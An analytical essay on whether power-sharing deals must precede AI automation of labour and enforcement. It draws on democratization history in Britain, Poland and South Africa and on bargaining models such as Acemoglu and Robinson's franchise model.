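# Power-sharing deals before AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials

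## Why might power-sharing deals have to come before automation is complete?

Rulers have rarely been able to run a country alone. They have needed farmers and factory hands to produce wealth, soldiers to fight, and police, clerks and tax collectors to carry out their orders. One family of theories in economics and political science holds that this need explains a good part of how democracy arose, because people whose cooperation rulers needed could demand votes and parliaments in return. AI systems may eventually do the producing, fighting and administering, and whoever controls them might then have little reason to bargain with anyone else. If so, people who want a lasting say in how they live may have to secure it while others still need them.

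*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that industrialization may have helped democracy spread, that automation could reverse this effect by making labour less valuable, and that dictatorship is more likely than not to become the normal form of government again. *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Rulers who get their income from oil have little reason to invest in their citizens, and rulers who get it from AI would be in a similar position. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need goes away. He added that repression is limited today because autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane people are willing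 to be. He lists AI companies among the actors to worry about, after three groups of governments.

### The terms of the argument

*Controllers* are the people who decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems, such as an executive who chooses which customers may run a company's strongest model, or a president who can order the army to adopt it. *Enforcers* are the soldiers, police and officials who carry out a ruler's orders, such as an officer whose unit has to clear protesters from a square. *Transformative AI* is AI able to do most of the work that now requires people, including the enforcers' work.

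*Dependence* is how much a ruler or controller would lose if a group stopped cooperating and nobody could replace it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) gives the example of the feudal lord, who specialised in violence and could not grow his own food. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to stop cooperating, and it requires coordination as well as dependence. A port may be unable to run without its crane operators, but they have leverage only if they can stop work together.

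A *pact* is a negotiated agreement in which those who hold power give up part of it for something they value, as when a king accepts a parliament's veto over taxes to get money for a war. *Power sharing* means giving others a lasting say in decisions, such as a vote for the legislature, rather than money or services, such as a monthly cheque. The *bargaining window* is the period in which those who hold power still depend enough on human cooperation to have a reason to trade power for it. For a port's crane operators, it lasts until machines can load ships without them.

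Simple bargaining theory shows why the controllers' dependence on workers matters so much. In the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, two parties agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have with no deal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this solution to humans and AI systems, but the same arithmetic works for workers and controllers. Suppose the two sides together produce T, the controllers alone could produce d, and the workers alone would have nothing. With equal bargaining skill, the workers get (T − d)/2.

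In an invented example, total output T is 100, and the controllers could make d = 20 of it alone. The workers get half the difference, which is 40. If automation raises d to 90, they get 5. Abundance alone does not fix this, because if T is 1,000 and d is 990, the workers still get 5. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that people who remain indispensable for creating value keep bargaining power over political decisions as well as wages.

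### The argument, premise by premise

1. Rulers share power when they need other people's cooperation. The test here is historical: did past rulers share power because they needed workers and soldiers, and why would they have given up power instead of promising benefits?
2. AI can replace the cooperation of workers and enforcers. How long controllers will need human workers is one question, and how long they will need human soldiers, police and officials is another, possibly with a different answer.
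3. Without that need, controllers lose their main reason to share power. The premise fails if people could keep a share of power without being needed.
4. Deals made earlier can outlast the need. That depends on what could keep a deal in force after the leverage is gone.
5. So people should make such deals earlier. For this to follow, a deal must really have to precede complete automation, and strikes, resignations and refusals must still be able to win one.

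Carvalho expects power to concentrate mostly through short-sighted, step-by-step adaptation to an AI economy. Each employer that automates a department and each ministry that automates an office may have a good reason to do so, but people still lose leverage. In its strongest form, the argument does not require controllers to be cruel or to plan anything.

Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. If controllers stop sharing power once they no longer need people, they seem to have little reason to honour an agreement made a few years earlier. This is a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of making a believable promise when one will later be able to gain by breaking it. For example, a king who promises to consult parliament only until his war is over has promised very little. The argument therefore works only if tearing up an existing arrangement is harder than refusing a new one.

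*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives some reason to think a power-sharing deal could last. It notes that political institutions can survive for centuries, partly because people can store and copy a constitution unchanged, and it lists commitment technology among the developments that could let groups lock in their views. But one of its examples is a regime that keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of a single, perfectly loyal model, so tools that could make a deal last could also entrench a dictatorship. What these tools preserve may depend on who has a say when they arrive. This seems a better reason to make a deal early than a general faith that old agreements will hold.

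### Broken dependence between classes

Carvalho's January 2025 discussion paper gives the most detailed account of why people might no longer be needed. He interprets many reforms of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as concessions to keep the peace. In his account, European elites transferred wealth and power to democratic states to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped production. This interpretation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who modelled the extension of the vote as a response to the threat of revolution. Industry also needed healthy and educated workers, so elites had a material interest in public schools and health care.

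Carvalho argues that AI would end an arrangement that survived steam and electricity because it takes over thinking. Earlier machines, he says, took over physical tasks, at which humans were never especially good, and displaced workers could move up to tasks that required thinking. He doubts that many higher-level tasks remain for workers displaced by AI. He illustrates this with a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, in which an AI system receives $100,000 and has three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the result. Carvalho observes that the main human left in this scenario is the owner of the $100,000.

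Carvalho then compares the owner with the feudal lord, who needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and many others, and was tied to them by traditional obligations. The lord could not withdraw to a private paradise, but a wealthy family with advanced robots perhaps could. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm the family's land and do the housework. The family no longer sells cars, hires staff or buys food, so there are few transactions left to tax. The state would lose revenue just as people without jobs needed more from it.

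Carvalho is therefore sceptical about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. Its supporters assume that democratic institutions will survive the concentration of the economy. He thinks elites who no longer depend on workers would have no incentive to fund it, or to keep public pensions and schools. He also does not expect conscience to motivate them, because elites who live apart from everyone else may lose the shared identity and empathy it depends on.

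This part of his account does not depend on a monopoly. If advanced AI is cheap and many firms can run it, a wider group of people with capital and connections will benefit, but they still won't need labour. Competition between AI companies might limit each company's power without making workers any more necessary.

Carvalho mentions the samurai as a milder historical case. These expert swordsmen lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could beat them. They became dispensable because a much larger group of people had become useful. In the AI case, no such group becomes useful, so past technological upheavals are an unreliable guide for either optimistic or pessimistic predictions.

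Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk and says that AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom. His claim that elites would have *no* incentive to pay also looks too strong. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, cites the Gulf states, where autocratic governments provide services to consolidate their power. Elites who don't need people's labour might likewise pay them to prevent unrest, without restoring people's right to vote. Von Knebel suggests that such autocracies could be the most stable kind, since they would have some popular support.

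Carvalho also argues for acting early, for a separate reason: policymakers are still partly behind a "veil of ignorance". People do not yet know whether they will be among the winners, so they have reason to protect the losers. One of his proposals is to choose some legislators by lot, which would be power sharing in the strict sense. His argument is probably weakest for the people who matter most here, those who already control leading AI systems, because they can make a fair guess about whether they will win.

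### Why unrest might not force a new settlement

Strikes and uprisings have forced rulers to make concessions before, but transformative AI could make both ineffective. This weakens the argument that mass unemployment would cause unrest and frighten those in charge into conceding a new social contract, perhaps with a universal income.

A strike hurts an employer because production stops. If machines do the work, the employer can dismiss every union member without losing any output.

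Many revolutionaries have faced a state with more soldiers and far more weapons. For their uprisings to succeed, they needed enough of those soldiers to stay away, hesitate or change sides. Each defection makes the next one safer, until the regime can no longer rely on much of its army. In East Germany in 1989, the security forces outgunned the demonstrators and still held back. Police and soldiers can wonder whether the crowd is right, or whether their own relatives are in it. Autonomous weapons have no such doubts or family ties, and factories can replace those that the crowd destroys.

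Unrest may also become harder to start. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quelled it.

Elections alone do not solve the problem. Suppose voters win a generous universal income, but a later government stops holding elections or a small group uses AI to seize power. Today people could respond with a general strike or mass protests. If neither works once automation is complete, the payments will last only as long as the new rulers choose to make them.

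This suggests that public anger could peak when it is least useful, because automation would both cause the grievance and remove people's leverage. The reasoning applies to complete automation, though. Protest may keep much of its force while some essential workers and enforcers are still human.

### Poverty, lost leverage and lost rights

Discussions of AI and jobs often treat three predictions as one: that people will become poor, lose leverage, and lose political rights. Any of these can happen without the other two.

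People can lose income, leverage or rights separately. If inflation halved the value of nurses' pay in a democracy, they would be poorer, but hospitals still could not open without them and they could still vote. As an example of lost leverage, Carvalho describes how offshoring and attacks on union power sharply reduced labour's share of income over the past fifty years. Mass unemployment and destitution did not follow, and American workers kept the vote. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, when their rulers still needed workers and soldiers. Being needed evidently does not protect people's rights unless they can also act together.

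The case for early deals depends most on the possibility that people end up comfortable but without influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a possible endpoint in its own right, in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real say over where civilization goes. People could get there by handing one decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable, keeping formal authority long after they have lost the means to use it. The paper adds that dependence on such systems need not end this way.

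*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction for poorer countries, between exploitation and exclusion. Colonialism was brutal, but it depended on people's labour. An economy that runs on AI might not, so people could lose their economic and political relevance as well as their income. According to the paper, this exclusion would divide classes more than nations, since elites in the Global South with capital and international networks would probably stay connected.

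These distinctions affect what would count as a remedy. A basic income would address poverty, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that governments could later withhold the money. It seeks an arrangement that would give people leverage comparable to workers' present ability to withhold their labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, more optimistically predicts that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and so relies on politics to prevent disempowerment.

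If that is right, people can keep their rights after losing their leverage, and the deals are much less urgent. Pensioners, who vote and draw an income although they cannot strike, give this view only limited support. They live in countries that still need the labour of nearly everyone younger, and their security may not carry over to a country whose rulers need nobody's labour.

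## Did past rulers share power because they needed workers and soldiers?

If rulers shared power because they needed people's cooperation, concessions should have come when some group stopped working, fighting or paying taxes, or seemed about to, and should have gone to that group. In Britain the timing fits fairly well, but the people who caused the most trouble often got nothing. Poland and South Africa fit better, although rulers there depended on the same workers for decades before giving them any say.

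### Britain in 1832, 1867 and 1884

Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote. Large landowners effectively chose many members of Parliament, and most of the growing industrial cities had none. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines and burning haystacks. These Swing riots spread to 2,818 incidents by the following spring. In November the Duke of Wellington's Tory government, which opposed reform, fell and Earl Grey's Whigs replaced it. Their reform bill survived a Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The Whigs then won an election that *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) describes as effectively a referendum on the bill, but the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn.

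The crisis came in May 1832, when Grey resigned and Wellington tried to form a government. The Political Unions, local associations that campaigned for reform, threatened to withhold taxes and urged people to exchange their banknotes for gold. According to the Peel Web, a site on British political history, people withdrew about £1.5 million from the Bank of England between 9 and 19 May. The government garrisoned many towns, according to UK Parliament's *Reform and the Birmingham connection*. Wellington failed, Grey returned, and the king reluctantly agreed to create enough Whig peers to outvote the Tories. The Lords then let the bill through by abstaining.

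So people mostly withheld, or threatened to withhold, money. Ministers stood to lose tax revenue, the Bank's gold and control of the large towns. They gave the vote to householders with property worth at least £10 a year in the towns and to tenants paying £50 in the counties, but not to the farm labourers who had rioted. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%.

Their riots may still have mattered. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the Whigs' results in 1831 with those in earlier elections. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the Whigs' share of seats. On the simplest estimates, the riots account for half of the Whigs' gain between 1830 and 1831. They could account for all of it on estimates that isolate their effect by using each constituency's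 travel time from the village where the riots began. Aidt and Franck conclude that frightened voters chose reform to prevent something worse.

In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) argue that the same voters wanted better policing. Landowners had to put down riots at their own expense, but the gentry had long opposed a professional police force because it might become a tool of the king. The Whigs first put all civil spending under Parliament's control, then gave taxpayers the vote, and in 1835 required towns to set up police forces. Cox and colleagues compare the new voters to shareholders, who invest only if they can check how managers use the money. Towns with Swing riots nearby later spent about 35% more per head on police, although the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Biographers describe only five of the 86 county MPs as both fearing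 revolution and supporting reform.

This account explains why the vote stopped at property owners better than it explains the panic of May 1832. It also counts against the hope that being needed protects the poor, because the government needed the cooperation of taxpayers, and part of what they paid for was control over the labourers.

In July 1866, after a Liberal reform bill had failed, the new Conservative government tried to stop the Reform League, a largely working-class campaign, from meeting in Hyde Park. The crowd tore down the railings and fought the police. The League defied another ban in May 1867, and the government backed down. That August, Benjamin Disraeli's bill gave the vote to most male householders in the towns and roughly doubled the electorate. Workers had not gone on strike in large numbers. Ministers risked losing control of London's streets, but Disraeli also wanted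 to pass a reform bill before the Liberals could pass their own.

Farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, when William Gladstone's Liberals extended the householder vote to the counties. The electorate grew from about 3 million to more than 5 million. The Lords held up the bill until Gladstone agreed with the Conservative leaders on how to redraw the constituencies. Aidt and Franck note that Radical and Liberal leaders organised that year's riots to put pressure on their own Whig allies. The labourers had been far more disruptive in 1830 but got nothing then, and the main bargain in 1884 was between two parties.

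### Poland from the strikes of 1988 to the Round Table

Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981 and then banned the independent trade union Solidarity. The army and riot police obeyed orders, and the strikes collapsed. By 1988 the government owed foreign creditors about $40 billion and could not repair the economy without large price rises. When it raised prices that year, workers struck at the Nowa Huta steelworks and the Gdańsk shipyard. Riot police stormed the steelworks in May, and the shipyard workers gave up without an agreement.

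In August coal miners in Silesia went on strike, followed by dockers in Szczecin and, once again, the shipyard workers. Coal was one of Poland's main sources of foreign currency. The strikers demanded that the government legalise Solidarity. On 31 August the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, met Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, who then persuaded the strikers to go back to work in return for talks. Many in the party still objected. Its Central Committee accepted Solidarity's return only after the party leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, and several colleagues threatened to resign in January 1989.

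The Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989 and produced a pact in the strict sense. The party legalised Solidarity and opened 35% of the seats in the lower house, and every seat in a new Senate, to free competition. It kept the rest of the lower house for itself and its allies, along with a strong presidency intended for Jaruzelski. In June Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. The party's smaller allies then changed sides, and by September Solidarity's Tadeusz Mazowiecki was leading the government.

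Poland's strikes of 1988 were much smaller than those of 1980, so lost output alone cannot explain the government's concession. The government needed workers to tolerate years of painful reform, and it could not secure that by sending riot police to clear a steelworks. Mikhail Gorbachev had also made it doubtful that Soviet troops would rescue an allied government, so imposing martial law again looked riskier than it had in 1981.

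### South Africa's dependence on Black labour

South Africa's apartheid economy could not run without Black workers. They dug the gold that earned much of the country's foreign currency, and by the 1970s factories also needed them for skilled jobs because there were too few white workers. But the country already depended on Black workers in 1946, when some 70,000 Black miners struck and police drove them back to work within a week, killing at least nine. The Black majority did not get the vote for almost another half-century.

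South African workers learned to act together during the 1970s and 1980s. A wave of strikes in Durban in 1973 helped persuade the government to legalise Black trade unions in 1979, partly because it hoped to control them. In 1987 more than 200,000 miners struck for three weeks. The mining companies dismissed tens of thousands, but the union survived. In June 1988, around two million workers stayed home to protest against a new labour law. Meanwhile, township residents refused to pay rent and boycotted white-owned shops. In 1985 foreign banks stopped renewing the country's loans, and a group of business leaders flew to Zambia to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement.

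The government first tried options that gave up less power. A new constitution in 1983 created chambers of parliament for Coloured and Indian South Africans but none for the Black majority, and from 1985 ministers relied on emergency rule. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela. Talks broke down in June 1992. In August the ANC and the unions held a two-day general strike of about four million people, and in September the government and the ANC reached a new understanding. Under the resulting pact, everyone got the vote. In return, the white minority got protection for property and civil servants' jobs, and any party with at least 5% of the seats could claim places in the cabinet for five years.

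The army and police were still loyal and far stronger than the ANC's guerrillas, so de Klerk was not about to be overthrown. But he could not make the economy grow by holding the country down. Of these cases, South Africa is the best evidence for the power of labour, although sanctions, debt and the end of the Cold War also pushed de Klerk to share power.

### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

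These countries are famous because their rulers bargained, so they cannot show how often rulers in similar trouble refused. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) looked for a pattern across 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, and a broader sample of up to 21 countries. They measured the threat to a government by counting revolutions in other countries, because a revolution nearby suggests to both rulers and rebels that one might succeed at home. Local riots and strikes are a poor measure of that threat, because whatever causes them may also cause reform.

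The data include 42 revolutionary events, in which rival armed groups with wide support each controlled parts of the state for at least a month. The main analysis uses the 16 most important, such as the French revolution of 1830. It follows each country over time and adjusts for income, schooling, urbanization, war and Europe-wide shocks.

One more revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major voting reform that year by 75%, which would turn a 4% chance into about 7%. The paper also reports a long-run effect of about 30 points, but in this kind of model that is the effect of one more revolution every year indefinitely, so the two-point figure is a better guide to the effect of a single revolution. Revolutions had a stronger effect on nearby countries and a weaker one on more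 unequal countries, where the rich had more to fear from voters.

The theory behind the test adapts Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Rulers choose between extending the vote and repression, and repression is better for them if they would lose less from it than from democracy, now and later. Suppose that an elite would lose 2 units a year under democracy, and that it cares about each year's loss 90% as much as the previous year's. Weighted this way, its total loss is 20 units. The elite extends the vote if it would lose 25 units by putting down the revolt, and sends in the troops if it would lose 10. How much it would lose through repression depends heavily on whether the enforcers are willing to carry it out.

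Aidt and Jensen therefore measured fear of revolt, not the need for people's labour. The evidence on strikes is weaker. They report that Kim (2007) found a correlation between strikes and voting reforms in 12 Western European countries from 1880 onwards, but that it does not hold up after accounting for lasting differences between countries or for shocks common to a period. They also concede that revolutions abroad may have posed a less direct threat, by helping reformers within the elite persuade their colleagues.

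### War and conscription

Rulers have also needed soldiers. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that a mass army fights well only if its conscripts are willing to make an effort, which gives rulers a reason to offer them the vote. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link between conscription and democracy with global data since the Napoleonic Wars. They found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime, when conscripts were fighting. They found no link between conscription and other aspects of democratization.

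Rulers' dependence on soldiers would explain this difference. In peacetime a ruler can punish or replace a reluctant conscript, but during a large war there may be nobody left to replace him. Britain's 1918 reform gave men who had served in the war the vote at 19, two years earlier than other men.

Aidt and Jensen's results point the same way but are less certain. Being at war raised the share of men with the vote by three to four percentage points, more than a revolution abroad did, but war did not reliably predict when countries passed reforms. Britain, Germany, Belgium and Italy all widened the vote in 1918 or 1919. So did Sweden and Norway, which had stayed neutral and had no returning army to reward, but had reason to worry about the Russian Revolution of 1917.

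Von Knebel thinks the need for armies did more for democracy than the fear of revolt. Wars also required higher taxes, and citizens could ask for the vote in return. His literature review also credits growing equality and the demand for educated workers. He gives less weight to the fear of revolt largely because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic, and because Libyans had plenty of guns but still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But private guns are a poor measure of the danger to a government, since outgunned crowds helped bring down East Germany's in 1989.

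### Industry and weapons as deeper causes

Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?*, whose forecast opened the case for early deals, traces both the labour and military explanations to industrialization. Landowners had good reason to fear that voters would divide their estates among tenants. Factory owners had less to fear, because a car factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites also had the interest in public schools that Carvalho describes. Refusing reform became more dangerous too, because people in cities could gather and organise more easily, long supply chains made disruption more expensive, and mass armies put weapons in the hands of commoners.

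Full automation would reverse most of this by making both strikes and draft resistance useless. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, because a population living on welfare payments might demand a much larger share of the wealth. Garfinkel describes the present, between industrialization and automation, as a valley where democracy happens to grow well.

Garfinkel also makes a simpler argument that doesn't rely on theory. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common among them for only about two hundred. Other trends that lasted about that long, such as Europe's witch-hunts, have ended. A reader of the essay objected that some trends last much longer, and that nobody has counted how many reverse. Garfinkel agreed that such a count would be useful. Without one, the comparison with witch-hunts is more a reason to be uncertain about democracy's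 future than a reason to predict its decline.

Aidt and Jensen found that income, schooling and urbanization mostly did not predict voting reform. This is evidence against the simple view that countries industrialize and then become democratic. It is weaker evidence against Garfinkel's account, because Aidt and Jensen leave open the possibility that slow changes determine whether a sudden shock is enough to bring about reform. Garfinkel says that his account cannot explain many historical cases on its own.

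The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* focuses on weapons. Armoured horsemen needed expensive equipment and years of training, which suited aristocracies. Guns made large numbers of ordinary men useful in battle, so a knight in his castle could no longer count on defeating a peasant revolt. Drones and other smart weapons may now make ordinary men less useful again.

One commenter points out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, but democracy took roughly another three centuries to spread. A defender of the essay could reply that the mass armies of Napoleon's time mattered more than the gun. But Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1814, and its kings kept control of the army for another century.

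Another commenter argues the reverse, that rulers share power with skilled soldiers who are numerous enough to need a vote and organised enough to demand one, while untrained recruits are too easy to replace. Athens, for example, relied on heavy infantry who were also its voters. Another comment adds the rowers of Athens' warships, who were often poor but whose skill kept its naval empire going. These comments fit the history better than the essay does, because they explain why some soldiers had leverage and others, with equally good weapons, did not.

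The longest dispute in the comments is about legitimacy. One participant argues that rulers will always need some consent, because no number of robots could protect a mine from a hostile population unless the owner was prepared to kill or expel the people living there. Another replies that the argument depends on whether rulers would be willing to do that. Colonial history suggests that some would.

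### Values, rival elites and the middle class

People may also have won the vote because beliefs about who deserved it changed. Aidt and Jensen tested this by counting influential liberal writers in each country, from a list of about 370, and found no significant link between that count and voting reform. A count of writers is a crude measure of what people believed, so this result is only weak evidence against the explanation.

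Votes for women are harder for the theory to explain. Aidt and Jensen leave them out because they wanted to measure how far property and class kept men from voting. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and with no apparent threat of revolution, after nearly a quarter of its adult European women had signed a petition. Families and employers had always depended on women's work, so that dependence alone doesn't explain the timing. Women's organised campaign mattered, and a change in what male voters and legislators thought was fair very probably did too.

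Competition within the elite explains other reforms. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of an elite may want a larger electorate even if nobody is threatening it. When few people can vote, a politician can win by giving jobs and favours to a small number of them. This is too expensive when the electorate is large, so politicians have to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Members of the elite who get few favours may therefore gain from letting more people vote. Cox and colleagues place their account of the 1832 reform mostly in this school, because the reform weakened the great landowners' hold on elections. In 1867 and 1884 the rivalry was more obviously between parties.

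Middle-class pressure is the most direct explanation for Britain's 1832 Reform Act. UK Parliament's *The Reform Act 1832* says that some Tories came to favour a limited reform because it would let the country use the middle class's wealth and influence. According to The Peel Web, the Whig cabinet hoped to satisfy the middle classes while preserving the aristocracy's power. This explanation only partly conflicts with the idea that rulers share power with people they need, since the middle class had money that the state wanted. But it suggests that rulers may use a concession to separate the people they need most from everyone else.

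### How much the need for cooperation explains

For thousands of years, rulers depended on peasants for food and taxes but almost never gave them a vote. Slaveholders depended even more directly on the people they enslaved. Being needed is therefore far from enough to win a share of power. It seems to have helped when people could also act together, and when forcing them to cooperate was expensive or did not work. Rulers' need for cooperation explains a good deal about when they shared power, but much less about whom they shared it with, which often depended on party advantage, property and beliefs about who deserved a vote.

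The relative importance of labour and military service probably changed over time. In Europe before the Second World War, the evidence is better for military service. Wartime conscription was associated with wider voting rights, and the fear of revolution depended on whether troops would suppress one, while the link between strikes and reform is fragile. Labour mattered more in Poland and South Africa, where the security forces remained loyal but could not make the economy work. These are only two cases, and outside pressure was strong in both, so they are weak support for a general rule.

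No past ruler could do without both workers and soldiers, so history doesn't directly test what would happen if rulers stopped needing people. Oil states come closest, but even they need police. History does support the modest claim that rulers' dependence on people gave those who organised a chance to bargain. It offers no example of people winning a share of power from rulers who could have replaced all of them.

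## Why would rulers give up power instead of promising benefits?

A ruler who fears a revolt can raise pensions or cut the tax on bread and still make every decision himself. He usually gives up less this way than by sharing power, because he can stop paying once the danger has passed. But people who expect him to stop may turn the offer down. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) models this problem. In the model, whether benefits are enough to prevent a revolt or rulers must extend the vote depends mostly on how often people can threaten them.

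### How the model works

The model has two players, a poor majority and a rich elite that starts with all the political power. Each group acts as one because its members all want the same thing. Everyone lives off capital, which here includes skills and land. The game goes on forever, and each period, say a year, has four steps.

1. Both sides learn whether the poor can revolt this year. In a quiet year a revolt would destroy the whole economy, so nobody would start one. In a dangerous year it would destroy only part of the economy, and the poor would take over the rest. Any given year is dangerous with probability q, whatever happened the year before.
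2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it refuses, it also sets the tax rate. The state pays out all tax revenue in equal shares.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate.
4. People put their capital to work and receive their income.

A revolt always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing. Once the elite extend the vote, it is permanent. Taxes have an upper limit because people can switch to less productive work at home, which the state can't tax.

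In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite threatened by a revolt has to offer the poor something better than revolting. It prefers transfers to extending the vote because it can stop paying them once the danger passes. The poor know this, so they count only the payments they expect to receive in dangerous years. If those years are common, the payments add up to more than a revolt is worth. If they are rarer than a threshold frequency, q*, even the highest possible transfers fall short, and the elite has to extend the vote.

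### A worked example

Suppose that each unit of capital earns 1 a year in the market and 0.5 at home, so the highest tax rate people will tolerate is 50%. The poor make up 80% of the population. Each poor person owns 0.25 units of capital and each member of the elite owns 4, so the average is 1. A revolt in a dangerous year would destroy 60% of the economy. People value each year's income 90% as much as the previous year's, so a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount.

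With no transfers and no revolt, a poor person earns 0.25 a year, which is worth 2.5. After a revolt, the poor, who are 80% of the population, would share an income of 0.4, or 0.5 each, which is worth 5. In a democracy, they would vote for the 50% tax. Each would keep half of 0.25 and receive a payment of 0.5, for a total of 0.625 a year, which is worth 6.25.

| Outcome | Value to a poor person | Value to a member of the elite |
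|---|---|---|
| No concession, no revolt | 2.5 | 40 |
| One year of the highest possible transfers | 2.875 | 38.5 |
| Permanent democracy | 6.25 | 25 |
| Revolt | 5 | 0 |

Both sides prefer democracy to a revolt, but the elite would much rather keep power and pay only when it must. If it pays the highest possible transfers in every dangerous year, a poor person gets 6.25 − 3.375(1 − q). The subtracted term is what the poor lose, compared with democracy, because payments stop in quiet years. The total equals 5, the value of a revolt, when q is at its threshold q*, about 0.63.

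If q is 0.5, the best possible transfers are worth about 4.6, and the poor would revolt unless they got the vote. If q is 0.8, a tax of about 41% in dangerous years is enough to prevent a revolt, and each member of the elite has 30, compared with 25 under democracy. If every year is dangerous, the elite funds a permanent welfare state with a tax of one third and never shares power.

Rulers give less power to people who can threaten them more often, because those people can enforce next year's payment by threatening again next year. People with only one opportunity to threaten need something that will still protect their interests after it has passed. The vote does this by letting them set future taxes themselves.

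Inequality makes transfers less effective. If each poor person owned 0.2 units of capital instead of 0.25, with total capital unchanged, q* would rise to about 0.72. The elite would then have to share power in some cases where transfers would previously have been enough.

### Welfare in Germany, votes in Britain

Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain a contrast in nineteenth-century Europe. Germany had the largest and best-organised workers' movement, but its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, responded by creating a welfare state instead of sharing power. Britain and France had weaker unions and no strong socialist parties, yet they extended the vote. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after losing the First World War.

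The contrast is not clear-cut, because German men over 25 could vote in national elections from the 1870s. But their parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. Germany's elite therefore restricted parliament's power more than the right to vote.

Britain fits the prediction that people use the vote to redistribute. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927, though a world war had also pushed them up, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. The British elite's motives are less clear. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey as wanting his 1832 reform to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. Rival explanations of democratization,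 such as party competition, are also strongest for Britain.

### A correction, and power by degrees

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, revised the formal result behind q*. The worked example shows a gap in the original result. Suppose q is 0.4 and the poor expect to get the vote in the next dangerous year. They would prefer one year of high transfers followed by that prospect to a revolt, so they would accept the transfers and wait. The elite could therefore delay the vote, but not every time, because then nobody would expect it. This happens for any q between about 0.145 and 0.63. Below that range, the next dangerous year is too far off for the poor to wait.

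The gap closes if the elite can share power in degrees. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) adapts the model so that the elite can give the majority any chance, from 0 to 1, of deciding policy in a given year. The elite gives the smallest chance that prevents a revolt, which is 1 − κ/(δ(1 − q)), where κ is the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy and δ is how much people care about next year compared with this one.

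With κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the majority gets two thirds of the power if the threat will never return, one third if it returns every other year on average, and none if it returns in at least two thirds of years (q ≥ 2/3). The elite no longer gain by delaying a concession, because the poor know that a later one would be worth no more to them than a revolt. The same researchers returned to this idea in *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction.

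### A threat that is about to disappear

Workers and enforcers whom AI is about to replace may be close to the extreme case where q is 0, meaning they can threaten those in power now but never again. In the worked example, the best transfers are then worth 2.875, which is the 2.5 a poor person has anyway plus a single payment of 0.375. A revolt is worth 5, so only power sharing would prevent one. The correction doesn't affect this case because there is no later dangerous year to wait for.

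A promise of universal income from the controllers of AI would be weak for the same reason. Each poor person would prefer transfers to a revolt only if they believed the elite would keep paying them about 0.24 a year indefinitely, with nothing forcing it to. That would almost double the 0.25 they earn themselves. An elite with some goodwill and enormous wealth might do it, but Acemoglu and Robinson rule this out by assuming that everyone cares only about their own income.

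People would also have to know that this was their last chance. In the model everyone knows q, but real workers may not realise they are losing their leverage until it is gone, especially if automation happens step by step, as Carvalho expects. If they wrongly believed they could strike again next year, they might settle for benefits.

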